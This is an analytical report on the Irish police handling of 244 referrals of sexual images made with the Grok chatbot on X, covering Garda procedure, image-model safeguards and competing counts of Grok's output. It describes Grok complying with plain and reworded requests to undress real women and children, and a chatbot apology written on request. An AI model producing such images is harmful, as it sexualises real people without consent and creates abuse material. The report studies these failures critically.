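# The Irish police investigation of 244 referrals of sexual images made with Grok

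## The 244 referrals in brief, and how Irish police handle reports of abuse images

On 3 March 2026 Angela Willis, an assistant commissioner of An Garda Síochána (the Garda, Ireland's national police service), told the artificial intelligence committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the force had 244 referrals about intimate images. Gardaí (police officers) believed that the images came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Press accounts conflict on how many of the referrals involved children. The Irish Times (2026), in *Number of Garda investigations into Grok AI images rises to 244*, quoted Willis as saying that the referrals were about abuse "relating to children", but RTÉ, in *Number of garda investigations into Grok AI rises to 244*, reported that around half concerned child sexual abuse material.

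Reporters and officials have used "report", "referral", "investigation" and "images" almost interchangeably, but the words count different things. A report is what someone files about something they saw online. A referral is a report that has reached the Garda for assessment, and it may turn out to involve no crime. Strictly, an investigation comes after that assessment, though gardaí sometimes use the word for the assessment as well. The number of images is the hardest to establish, since a single report can contain tens to hundreds of them, according to Hotline.ie's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

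### Grok, X and the bodies that handle reports

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok. On X, which Musk also controls, users can ask Grok questions or request pictures. At the end of December 2025, X added a button for altering any image on the network, as The Journal reported in *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse material*. Using AI to make a real person in a photograph look undressed, or nearly so, is called nudification. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, as The Irish Times noted in *'Concerns remain' around Grok despite X's assurances, says Minister* (2026), and a Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company, runs the network in the EU. At least part of the business is therefore within the Garda's jurisdiction.

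In Irish statute, sexual images of children are still called "child pornography". Police and charities mostly use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. "Intimate image" is a wider legal category that also includes images of adults.

National bureaus and local detectives share the work within the Garda. The Garda National Protective Services Bureau, with 85 staff, oversees the policing of sexual crime and child protection. Its ten-person Online Child Exploitation Unit looks at incoming material first. Willis gave these numbers to the Oireachtas children's committee and described the unit as a triage unit, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Dáil mention for Mullingar Cyber Crime office*. Material that gets through triage goes to the 27 local divisional protective services units, which have about 300 people in total. These units investigate nearly all sexual offences against children,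 while the national bureau leads the more complex cases, as the Policing Authority explained in *Oversight of Policing Response to Child Sexual Abuse 2023*.

The Garda National Cyber Crime Bureau is a separate body of 84 people, with a head office in Dublin and hubs in Wexford, Cork, Galway and Mullingar. It examines phones and computers that gardaí seize in any kind of criminal case, including murder and fraud. On 14 January 2026, its head, Detective Chief Superintendent Barry Walsh, gave the Oireachtas media committee an earlier figure of 200 Grok reports.

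The Irish Internet Hotline, a non-profit organisation that runs Hotline.ie, has taken reports of illegal content from the public since 1999. It is funded by the Department of Justice, the EU and member companies, including technology firms. Gardaí gather the evidence, but the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) decides whether a serious case goes to court.

### From report to charge

Most referrals of suspected child abuse images start in the United States. Technology companies there report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports on to police forces around the world. It received more than 20 million reports from companies in 2024, by the count in the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. Walsh told the media committee that the vast majority of the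 Garda's referrals come by this route, and that Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media and online safety regulator, supplies some of the rest. The total went from about 13,300 in 2024 to about 25,500 in 2025. Walsh put part of the rise down to an American law that made such reporting mandatory, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse images generated by Grok*. (The same article calls the yearly totals "images". The Journal has them as referrals, which fits Walsh's account of where they come from.)

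Analysts at the Irish hotline check each report against Irish law before forwarding any to gardaí. The hotline processed 61,317 reports in 2025, of which only 8,605 came directly from the public. Another 5,011 came from leads that its own analysts followed, and the remaining 47,701 came from hotlines abroad. In 2025 the analysts confirmed 7,877 reports of child abuse material, sought the removal of the content and forwarded the reports to gardaí. They also confirmed 862 reports of intimate image abuse. They found nothing illegal in nearly 4,000 reports, and about 6,500 more went no further because the content had already gone, the analysts could not reach it, the report gave too little detail or the matter lay outside the hotline's remit. The hotline does not pay for access to abuse sites, and when many of them began to charge in 2025, the number of reports it could act on fell by 53%.

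Gardaí also act on some images they come across themselves, but they do not monitor social media. Detective Chief Superintendent Colm Noonan of the protective services bureau called active monitoring "not feasible" because of the volume, The Irish Times reported in *Gardaí identify 55 child sex abuse victims amid 'sadistic rise'*. So a Grok image that no person or company reports will probably never reach an Irish officer, which is one reason to be careful about treating a count of referrals as a count of offences.

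Once a referral arrives, someone has to decide whether the content is criminal in Ireland. Many cases end at this stage. Willis told the children's committee that "not all of them reach the standard that breaches criminality here". If the ten people in the Online Child Exploitation Unit had looked at all 25,500 referrals from 2025, each would have handled about 2,550, or roughly ten every working day.

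Police do not exclude an image of a child from this process just because it was made with AI. In *Recognising and Responding to Online Abuse*, Burke and Byrne (2025), two detectives from the unit, told youth workers that a pornographic deepfake of a child counts as child pornography. Detective Superintendent Michael Mullen of the cyber crime bureau also told the media committee that "AI's treated exactly the same as a real image." Images of adults raise harder legal questions.

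Gardaí then have to find both the victim and whoever was behind the account. To find the person behind the account, they work from usernames and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Walsh said the people responsible "have to be identified, if that's possible", according to The Irish Post's *Oireachtas meeting hears gardaí are investigating 200 reports of Grok abuse images*. An IP address usually leads to a subscriber, who may share the connection with a household, and an account name may not be anyone's real name.

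Victims may sometimes be easier to trace in nudified pictures than in other abuse material, because a nudified picture starts from an ordinary photograph. Burke and Byrne describe young people who turn classmates' selfies or social media pictures into sexual images and share them in private groups. In such cases, the school may identify the culprit faster than a records request would. That is less likely when a stranger takes the photograph from a public account.

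Requesting records takes up much of the time. Gardaí generally follow up the online traces with a warrant, in Ireland or abroad, and Walsh said that a foreign warrant means "a much longer process". X's Dublin base might reduce the delay, but Willis warned the AI committee that progress would depend on the platform's cooperation and that evidence could be in another jurisdiction.

Gardaí also have two ways of getting information from another country. They can contact the police there directly, which is how they begin when a child needs protection. To use the information in court, they may need mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one state to another, as Willis explained in the Irish Examiner's *Advances in AI and technology mean children face 'more sinister forms of exploitation'*. An investigator can therefore know who a suspect is for some time before having evidence that a judge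 will accept.

If a report leads to an address in Ireland, gardaí can search the property and seize devices. Local officers with special training, known as digital evidence first responders, help with the search and with preserving evidence. The cyber crime bureau does the full examination and ranks requests by the risk it sees in each, according to An Garda Síochána's policy *Garda National Cyber Crime Bureau (Including Digital Evidence First Responders)* (2025). A case with no child in immediate danger may therefore have to wait.

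The bureau opened 607 cases between January and mid-December 2025 and closed 569, according to the justice minister's answer in *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 581* (2025). In the three years before that, it had closed more cases than it opened. Child sexual exploitation material was the largest category, but the 607 cases cover every type of crime. That is a small number compared with 25,500 referrals, even allowing that one case can cover many referrals and that not every case needs a forensic examination. Examiners can often recover deleted pictures from a phone. This may help less with Grok, because a user can make and post an image on X without saving a copy. The company's records of the account would then be the better evidence.

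Finally, gardaí send a file to the DPP, who may direct a charge or decide against one. Walsh said that even "a very quick prosecution" could take a number of months from the first report, including the time spent on the file. Gardaí choose not to take some cases this far. Teenagers who consensually exchange sexual pictures of themselves technically break the law on child pornography, but Burke and Byrne say that gardaí use their discretion with them. When a child has made the image, officers may visit the family with Tusla, the state child protection agency, and treat the case as a welfare matter.

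### What the victim identification team found

Since July 2024, a team in the cyber crime bureau has examined the abuse images and videos on seized devices to identify the children in them. Its members study the pictures and the files' metadata, which can include information about time, place or equipment. When they identify a child in Ireland, they ask the protective services bureau to visit. They send details of children elsewhere in Europe to Europol, the EU's police agency, and details of children outside Europe to Interpol.

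Garda Síochána published the results in *Ongoing Investigations into Identification and Safeguarding Victims of Online Child Sexual Abuse* on 17 October 2025. The team had identified 40 children, 16 in Ireland and 24 abroad. It had tentatively identified another 52 and sent what it knew about them to other police forces. It had also reviewed more than 30,000 files and uploaded them to Interpol's database of child abuse images. Almost 900 of those files, about 3%, involved victims previously unknown to police.

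In August 2024, for example, material on an Irish suspect's device led to a referral to Germany, where police found two children and arrested their father. In July 2025, the team found three children in Ireland whom a suspect in another country was exploiting online. The Irish Times reported that their parents did not know about the exploitation.

The release leads with a larger figure, 55 child victims "in the last 15 months". This adds the team's 16 children in Ireland to 39 identified by the Online Child Exploitation Unit, but the 39 are for 2025 alone. According to figures in The Anglo-Celt's *55 Victims of Online Child Sex Abuse Identified*, the unit had identified 73 in 2024, so a full count for the 15 months would probably be higher. Willis later told the children's committee that gardaí had identified 151 children worldwide during 2025, 16 of them in Ireland. That is hard to reconcile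 with 39 in Ireland by October of the same year, unless Willis was giving only one bureau's count.

These figures count children found, not people charged by gardaí. Finding children is the more urgent aim when abuse is still going on. The team also starts with a device already in police hands, when an ordinary investigation would be well advanced, whereas the Grok referrals start with a picture on a website and, often, an account name.

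### Capacity, and AI for sorting images

At the hearing on 3 March, Naoise Ó Cearúil, a TD (a member of the lower house), asked whether gardaí actively monitor the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Willis said that they do not, although they have the technical skill and will investigate if evidence comes to them. "It's down to capacity", Willis said, as The Journal reported in *Gardaí 'not actively monitoring' the dark web, says assistant commissioner*. Willis saw "huge opportunities" for AI tools there but said the force had not assessed any. This gap probably has little to do with the 244 referrals, since Grok works on an open, public network, but it does show how far the Garda relies on other people to bring it cases.

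Plans to use AI to review abuse images were further along, but they also depended on legislation from the Oireachtas. Willis told the committee that once the legislation was in force, gardaí would use AI to go through CCTV footage and "thousands of images of online child sexual exploitation material". Software would process and filter the files, and a human would make every decision. Willis expected this to save time and reduce officers' exposure to the material. The Irish Examiner, in *AI 'will not solve core challenges of policing', gardaí to tell committee*, described the technology as facial recognition and reported that a new code of practice would govern its use.

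The victim identification team already has tools that help it recognise known abuse material, but they work poorly on newly generated images, which have no earlier copy on file to match. If the number of such images keeps growing, officers will have to sort more of them by eye until the new tools arrive. These staff were under pressure before Grok. In its review of 2023, the Policing Authority, then the oversight body, hoped that investment in IT would ease the shortage of resources in the protective services bureau and protect the welfare of its staff.

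Its successor, the Policing and Community Safety Authority, appeared at the same hearing. In its opening statement, *PCSA addresses the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the authority said that the Garda had already begun to adopt AI and that planned laws on recording devices and live facial recognition would probably increase its use. The authority has asked the force to publish a framework of the safeguards it will apply when considering a new technology.

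## May 2025 to January 2026: how Grok came to produce sexualised images of real people

The images reported to the Garda were made with Grok, which can produce a new image from a photograph and a written request. Grok had been able to make images since August 2024, but it was not widely used to undress strangers in photographs until the last days of 2025. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's public account on X in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

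### How an image model edits a photograph

An image model learns statistical links between words and visual patterns, such as how fabric folds or what a beach usually looks like, from a very large collection of pictures paired with text. To edit a photograph, the software turns the photograph and the request into numbers, and the model generates a picture that fits both. Many models start with random noise and clean it up in steps, each bringing the picture closer to the request. Others build the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones already in place, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Grok's generator is a model called Aurora, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

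The model usually keeps the parts of the photograph that the request does not touch, such as the face, the pose and the room, close to the original, and fills in the rest with something plausible. The photograph does not show the body under the clothes, so the body in a nudified picture is a guess based on other people's bodies, attached to a real face. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro whose photograph X users altered in this way, spoke of "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine" in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

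Replacing a coat with underwear is technically the same operation as replacing it with a raincoat, so a developer who wants the model to do only the second has to add that limit.

### Where safeguards can sit

A developer can add safeguards at several stages. It can start by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data, especially child sexual abuse material. This makes the model worse at producing such material, but a model trained on swimwear advertisements and ordinary family photographs can still produce it by combining the two. Dani Pinter, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, told Reuters that X had failed to remove abusive images from its training material. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim. The developer can also train the finished model further so that it declines certain requests.

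A request filter works later, when someone uses the tool. It checks the text before the model runs, and can also check whether an uploaded photograph shows a real person or a child. Users can often get past a text filter by rewording the request. An output filter partly avoids this problem because it examines the finished picture. The company can also cap the number of pictures each account makes, charge for them, or ban users. These limits do not change what the model can make, though a payment record might later help police identify a user.

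Grok had some limits in early January, but they were loose. In seven of the cases that Reuters examined, Grok carried out only part of the request, sometimes stopping at underwear. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that studies online platforms, found that plain requests worked, so users did not need to trick the system. X had software that recognised known CSAM from digital fingerprints of earlier copies, but this is little use against newly generated images.

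xAI had also made the job harder for itself. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity. A service that blocks all nudity needs a filter that can recognise nudity. A service that allows it for invented or consenting adults needs to know who is in the picture and whether they agreed, and the picture alone will not show that.

### A nudifier inside a social network

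Nudification apps had existed for years, but Reuters described them as mostly confined to niche websites and channels on the messaging app Telegram, where they took some effort or money to use. The user had to find the app, save the victim's photograph, upload it, and find somewhere to post the result. On X, a user only had to type a sentence under the photograph. The Grok account then replied with the picture in the same thread, where the victim and everyone else could see it.

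Yukari, for example, posted a photograph just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to undress her, but she assumed that the chatbot would not do it. Pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X. When she protested on the site, other users asked for more explicit ones.

Most people who mentioned Grok did so under someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, a short study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions to Grok, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Software classed 83% of the image requesters whose profile picture showed a face as male, though only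 30% of profile pictures showed a face.

The Grok account posted images publicly, which made the harm worse but also let researchers collect and count them. Researchers had no comparable view of Grok's separate app and website, where users made pictures in private.

### From the first reports to the surge

Reports emerged in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to replace women's clothes with swimwear or underwear. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) traces the problem back to years of sexual abuse on the platform. Gizmodo reporters tried Spicy Mode after its release in August and found that it undressed women more readily than men, according to Novak's *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The same month, a group of organisations wrote to xAI to warn about the direction of its image tools. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project,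 a watchdog group that signed the letter, told Reuters that they had called the generator "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

Requests for Grok to undress people increased through December, and late that month Musk announced the one-click editing button. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December. Conger and colleagues date it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

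The two accounts can both be right. The Center, a non-profit that researches online hate, put Grok's output at 4.6 million images for the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, and The New York Times counted 4.4 million for the last nine of those days. That leaves roughly 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, which would be well over half of what Grok posted in the nine days before Musk's picture. So use was probably already climbing when Musk joined in, and then rose several times over.

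On 2 January Musk replied with laughing emojis to edited pictures of famous people in bikinis. Four days later Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, wrote that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

xAI gave almost no explanation during these days. Some news reports quoted an apology from the Grok account for posting a sexualised image of two girls on 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written the apology at a user's request and that xAI had not issued it. A chatbot will apologise on request, so the apology does not show that anyone at xAI had investigated. The same caution may apply to a post about "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, attributed to Grok.

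### The paywall, the block and what still worked

On 9 January (8 January in American reports), X stopped the Grok account from making pictures for non-paying users, though they still had access to the editing button and the separate app and website. Paying users could still request the same kinds of images, as Futurism noted in its timeline. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it.

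X announced a broader block on 14 January. It said Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying or non-paying users, anywhere in the world. X also said it would stop Grok from generating such pictures, but only in places where they are illegal.

The public account did change. AI Forensics found that around half of the images in its late December sample showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The drop came before or just as X announced the block, so X had probably tightened its filters without saying so, although the paywall had also changed who was using the tool. Conger and colleagues reported that after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced other close-fitting outfits. The app and the website still allowed sexual content.

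For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the announcement, using fictional situations in which the person pictured had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

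The samples are small and the reporters chose the requests, so the rates (82% and 67%) do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users' requests. The comparison with the other companies is more informative because it shows that refusing was technically possible for similar products at the time.

Later reports on the safeguards are mixed. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described them as effective against the more obvious requests but weak against inventive ones. By 19 March xAI had restricted image generation on the app and website to paying subscribers. In June, Wired reported that people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes, five months after the promised block. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relayed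 the finding that such pictures were still on Grok's own platform. Pictures still online in June could date from before the block, in which case xAI had failed to remove old images rather than to prevent new ones.

However, some of the complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission that Novak obtained came from Grok users annoyed that it now blocked requests it used to carry out. One user in Minnesota complained that the same picture and wording that had worked before no longer did. These complaints are anecdotal, but the people who made them had no reason to make xAI's filters look good. In September PCWPlus, a Hungarian technology site, summarised findings by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in similar terms, saying that X had restricted Grok more tightly but had not got rid of the abuse material that its users posted.

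### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure Grok's output in the weeks around New Year. They used different definitions, but press reports often quoted their results side by side as if they had counted the same thing.

Bouchaud, of AI Forensics, also collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in minimal attire. It classified 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Gemini estimated that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger.

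The 2% covers every picture of a young-looking person, whatever they were wearing, including people who looked 18 and would be adults. (AI Forensics' policy brief later changed the wording to "under 18".) Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, 0.15% of the sample. It is hard to tell from a picture, by eye or with software, whether someone is 17 or 19. The collection was also incomplete, according to Bouchaud, and most of it predates the peak of the surge.

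Reuters reviewed public requests sent to Grok over ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on Friday 2 January. It counted 102 attempts to have Grok edit photographs to make the people in them appear to be wearing bikinis. Grok fully carried out at least 21 and partly carried out seven more, about 27% in total. Most of the targets were young women, but Reuters could not establish most of their identities or ages. Grok may not have refused all of the other 74, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and in at least one case Reuters could not tell whether Grok had produced the picture. Ten minutes is too short to give a reliable daily rate, and Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

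Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed what the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and identified about 6,700 images an hour as "sexually suggestive or nudifying". Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) first reported the figure. It combines both categories, so it is not a count of undressed images alone.

According to TechSpot, Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, the account posted about 7,900 images an hour. The New York Times' count averages about 20,000 an hour over nine days. Oh's data probably captured only part of what Grok posted, though the day may have been unusually quiet.

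On 7 January, Wired published an analysis by AI Forensics of about 800 pictures and videos from Grok's website and app. Almost 10% appeared to be photorealistic sexual material involving very young people. Google had indexed some Grok content that was supposed to be private, so outsiders could find it in search results, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*.

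This sample can't be used to estimate what Grok's users made overall, because it contains only what a search engine happened to find, which may be far more extreme, or less extreme, than what most users made. The apparent ages are again judgements from pictures. Still, the sample is one of the few sources on what Grok produced in private, and the material was much more explicit than what the public account typically posted.

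The largest estimate, about three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published it on 22 January. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. They defined an image as "sexualized" if it was a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or of a person with sexual fluids. An AI tool flagged 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample. To find images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and then checked by eye whether the person was clearly under 18. They counted 101 such images.

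The scaling from there is simple multiplication. The published totals imply a full set of about 4,621,000 images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231:

- 12,995 × 231.07 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 × 231.07 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images that appear to show children

The group's figures amount to an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days, including one of a child about every 41 seconds.

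With a random sample of this size, chance alone would change the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, and the usual margin of error puts it between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. "About 23,000" is a fair summary, but the 23,338 in the group's table is more precise than the data can support.

Errors in sorting the pictures could affect the count more than chance. The group reported an F1 score of 95% for its tool, a measure that combines the share of flagged pictures that were correct with the share of true ones that the tool found. The check by eye would remove adults the software had mistaken for children, but would not add children it had missed. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have kept some of the worst pictures out of the count.

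The definition sets a bigger limit on what the figure means. An ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear counts as sexualised. The researchers did not collect the requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person was real, whether they had consented or whether the original was already sexual. It would be a mistake to read the result as three million nudified victims. (The Deputy Prime Minister of Sweden was one real person whom the group did identify in the images.)

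Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for The New York Times. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images, and reviewed a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% were sexualised images of women and extrapolated this to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, an estimate they called conservative. One would expect it to be lower than the Center's because it leaves out men and uses a different test of what is sexual.

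As hourly rates, the estimates are 6,700 images for Oh, about 8,300 for The New York Times and about 11,400 for the Center. These are fairly close, given that the three teams used different data and definitions. All three leave out the app and website, and only the Center produced a total for children. None counted images by country, so the totals can't be used to estimate reliably how many of the people pictured were in Ireland.

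### X's defence and Musk's "literally zero"

X's stated policy was to remove illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, permanently suspend the accounts responsible, and work with governments and police. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who made illegal material with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it. xAI answered many journalists with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

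Removal was slow for at least some of the material. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January. By then the newest of them was a week old. The figures do not show whether X or the users removed the other 72.

xAI set out the legal version of its position in July 2026, when it sued a Grok user in Texas. Its complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and cited terms of service that ban users from undressing real people. The argument has some force, because it is the user who picks the victim and makes the request. But xAI and X decided what Grok would do with that request and where the result would appear, and they belonged to the same group. AI Forensics argued that a company cannot call misuse unforeseeable when its system carries out plain requests without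 any trickery. The warning letter of August 2025 supports that, as does the other companies' refusal of requests that Grok accepted.

On 14 January, the day the block was announced, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" made with Grok, adding "Literally zero." His statement covered only nudity, and only what he personally knew. Sexualisation depends on how a picture presents a person, who may be clothed. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a legal category whose boundaries vary by country. It can include pictures without nudity, and may exclude an innocent family photograph of an undressed child.

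Most of the measurements do not contradict Musk's post. Bouchaud's 30 pictures were of people in minimal attire, some of whom may have been adults. The Center's figure of 23,000, published eight days after the post, is an estimate of sexualised images. Both findings could be true even if Grok had made no naked pictures of children.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess suspected CSAM, had stronger evidence. Its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), published on 8 January, described material from a dark web forum whose users boasted of making it with Grok. The foundation's analysts judged the images to be CSAM under UK law, and some involved partial nudity. The link to Grok rests partly on the users' own claims, and the foundation said only that the images "appear" to come from the tool. An analysis of the 800 recovered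 items, which Wired had published the day before, also supports the link.

By 14 January there was public evidence, though not conclusive, that Grok had produced such images. Image counts cannot show whether Musk had seen that evidence, but his "literally zero" was at least an unreliable description of what Grok had made. In September, a woman who had been abused as a child alleged that Grok had made new illegal pictures from photographs of her. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reported her allegation alongside Musk's earlier denial.

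xAI's own figures are hard to fit with the idea of a negligible problem. Its July complaint put its reports of CSAM to NCMEC, the American clearing house, at 73,604 so far in 2026 and linked them to at least 244 arrests. (The match with the Garda's 244 referrals is a coincidence.) Those reports may include photographs that users uploaded as well as pictures that Grok made, so they are not a count of Grok's output either. By November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, X had dropped the mockery and replied with a long statement about protecting children, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reported.

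## January to March 2026: from 200 reports to 244 referrals

The Garda gave its first figure for Grok on 14 January, the day X announced its wider block, and a higher one on 3 March. Both officers who gave the figures added caveats, which matter more than the increase.

### 14 January: 200 reports

Grok took up most of the media committee's hearing, although the Oireachtas (2026) had listed the topic as the regulation of online platforms and support for online safety. Three other organisations gave evidence alongside the Garda. Walsh's written statement called the use of an AI app to show children and adults undressed "an abhorrent disregard of personal dignity", according to O'Donovan's *What we learned from Media Committee's hearing on Grok*, but the number came out only when committee members asked questions.

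In the Irish Post's account of the hearing, Brian Brennan, a TD, asked what gardaí were doing about X. Walsh replied that they had received "reports and referrals" of content on the platform and were investigating. Another TD, Peter Cleere, asked how many investigations were under way. Walsh said that as of that morning there were "200 reports that are being investigated", involving content that was CSAM or was "indicative" of it. A third TD, Joanna Byrne, then asked whether all the images under investigation were from Grok, and Walsh confirmed that they were. The speakers had therefore already mixed up investigations, reports and images before any journalist wrote about the hearing.

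The word "indicative" probably means that the material looked like CSAM but nobody had yet confirmed it. This fits Walsh's explanation in the same session that gardaí have to assess content "to make sure it's criminal". The Irish Examiner interpreted Walsh the same way, reporting that gardaí still had to show that the images were criminal before going further. The 200 were therefore suspected cases at different stages of checking. In the answers that reporters quoted, Walsh did not say how many cases gardaí had already confirmed.

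All 200 reports concerned images distributed on X, according to The Irish Times' *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of alleged AI-generated child sex abuse material*. This makes the link to Grok easier to believe, because a picture that the Grok account posts in a public thread is simple to attribute. It also means the count probably excludes pictures made in Grok's separate app and shared in a group chat, unless they later appeared on X.

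### 3 March: 244 referrals

Willis spoke to a different committee, the one on artificial intelligence, which had invited the Garda to discuss AI in policing. The Irish Examiner's preview of the opening statement covered facial recognition, CCTV and online fraud but gave no figure for Grok.

Reporters who covered the session agree that Willis gave a total of 244, linked it to Grok, and said about half of the cases concerned child abuse imagery. They disagree about what the other half might be.

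The Irish Times, which has the fullest account, quotes Willis as saying that the 244 referrals concerned intimate image abuse "relating to children that we believe have been generated through AI". Willis then clarified that all 244 related to Grok and that gardaí had received "less than 10" cases about AI-made intimate images of adults. Later Paul Murphy, a TD for People Before Profit, asked whether any of the investigations were into the management of X. In reply, Willis said that about half of them "do relate to child abuse imagery, or child pornography as it is defined".

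RTÉ reported that around half of the 244 investigations related to child sexual abuse material. Holmes, in *Grok management prosecutions for AI child abuse images not ruled out*, a story for the Press Association news agency, gave the same proportion but called the 244 "referrals about AI image abuse". Neither account includes the remark about fewer than ten adult cases. The Journal also reported "around half", but it should not count as a separate source because its wording is so close to Holmes's that it probably used the agency's copy.

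### Whether the other half concern adults

Someone who read only RTÉ or the Press Association could easily conclude that about 122 referrals were about children and the other 122 about adults, though neither outlet wrote that. The Irish Times better fits another reading, that nearly all of the 244 were about children but only about half met the legal definition of child pornography.

The adult reading is hard to reconcile with the remarks The Irish Times quoted. Willis described the whole group as relating to children, and 122 adult cases would be more than twelve times the "less than 10" that Willis gave. The Irish Times could have misheard one of these remarks, but it would have to have misheard both for the adult reading to be correct.

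January's figure also counts against the adult reading. Walsh had described all 200 reports as CSAM or indicative of it. If 122 of the 244 referrals in March were about adults, at least 78 of those 122 would have to be among Walsh's 200, because only 44 referrals had been added since. Gardaí may well have found that a few people who looked like children were over 18, but 78 such mistakes in seven weeks seems unlikely, and Willis would then have had far more than ten adult cases to report.

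The way cases reach the Garda makes it even less likely that many of the referrals involve adults. Most referrals come through NCMEC, whose work is about children, while adults generally have to come forward themselves. According to Sherlock in *Need for legislation on services creating sexualised images for adults, TD says*, Willis told the children's committee that for images of adults "we need a complainant", and that someone must also have shared the image. Gardaí can investigate abuse images of children without a complainant and even if nobody has shared them.

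The phrase "as it is defined" also points to a legal test. Intimate image abuse of a child is broader than child pornography, which has its own definition in the 1998 Act. Irish campaigners and journalists use the broader term too. *Sharp rise in intimate image abuse of children 'a wake-up call'* (Murray, 2026) reported on advocates' warnings in June. Grok mostly put people into swimwear and underwear, so many of the pictures of children were probably sexualised but might not meet the statutory definition.

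So the second reading is the better one, but it leaves several things open:

- "About half" may be half of 200 or half of 244. Murphy's question mentioned the 200 investigations from January, and Willis was answering Murphy. RTÉ and Holmes applied the proportion to the new total. The result is about 100 in one case and about 122 in the other.
- Gardaí may have assessed the remaining cases and found that they did not meet the definition, or may not have assessed them yet. If they were still waiting, the number that qualified could have risen after 3 March.
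- The adult cases may be part of the 244 or additional to it. If they are part of it, at least 235 referrals concern children. Willis also spoke of adult images made with AI in general, so some of these may have nothing to do with Grok.
- Some of the pictures may show invented children rather than real ones. "Relating to children" could cover both.

The small number of adult cases is a poor guide to how many adults in Ireland Grok was used against. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's worldwide sample, fewer than 1% of the sexualised images clearly showed a child. If at least 235 of the 244 Irish referrals concern children, the Irish proportion is at least 96%. Grok's users in Ireland would have to be very different from users elsewhere to explain that gap. It is much more likely that companies look for abuse images of children and report them, whereas an adult victim has to find the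 image, recognise it as a crime and contact the police.

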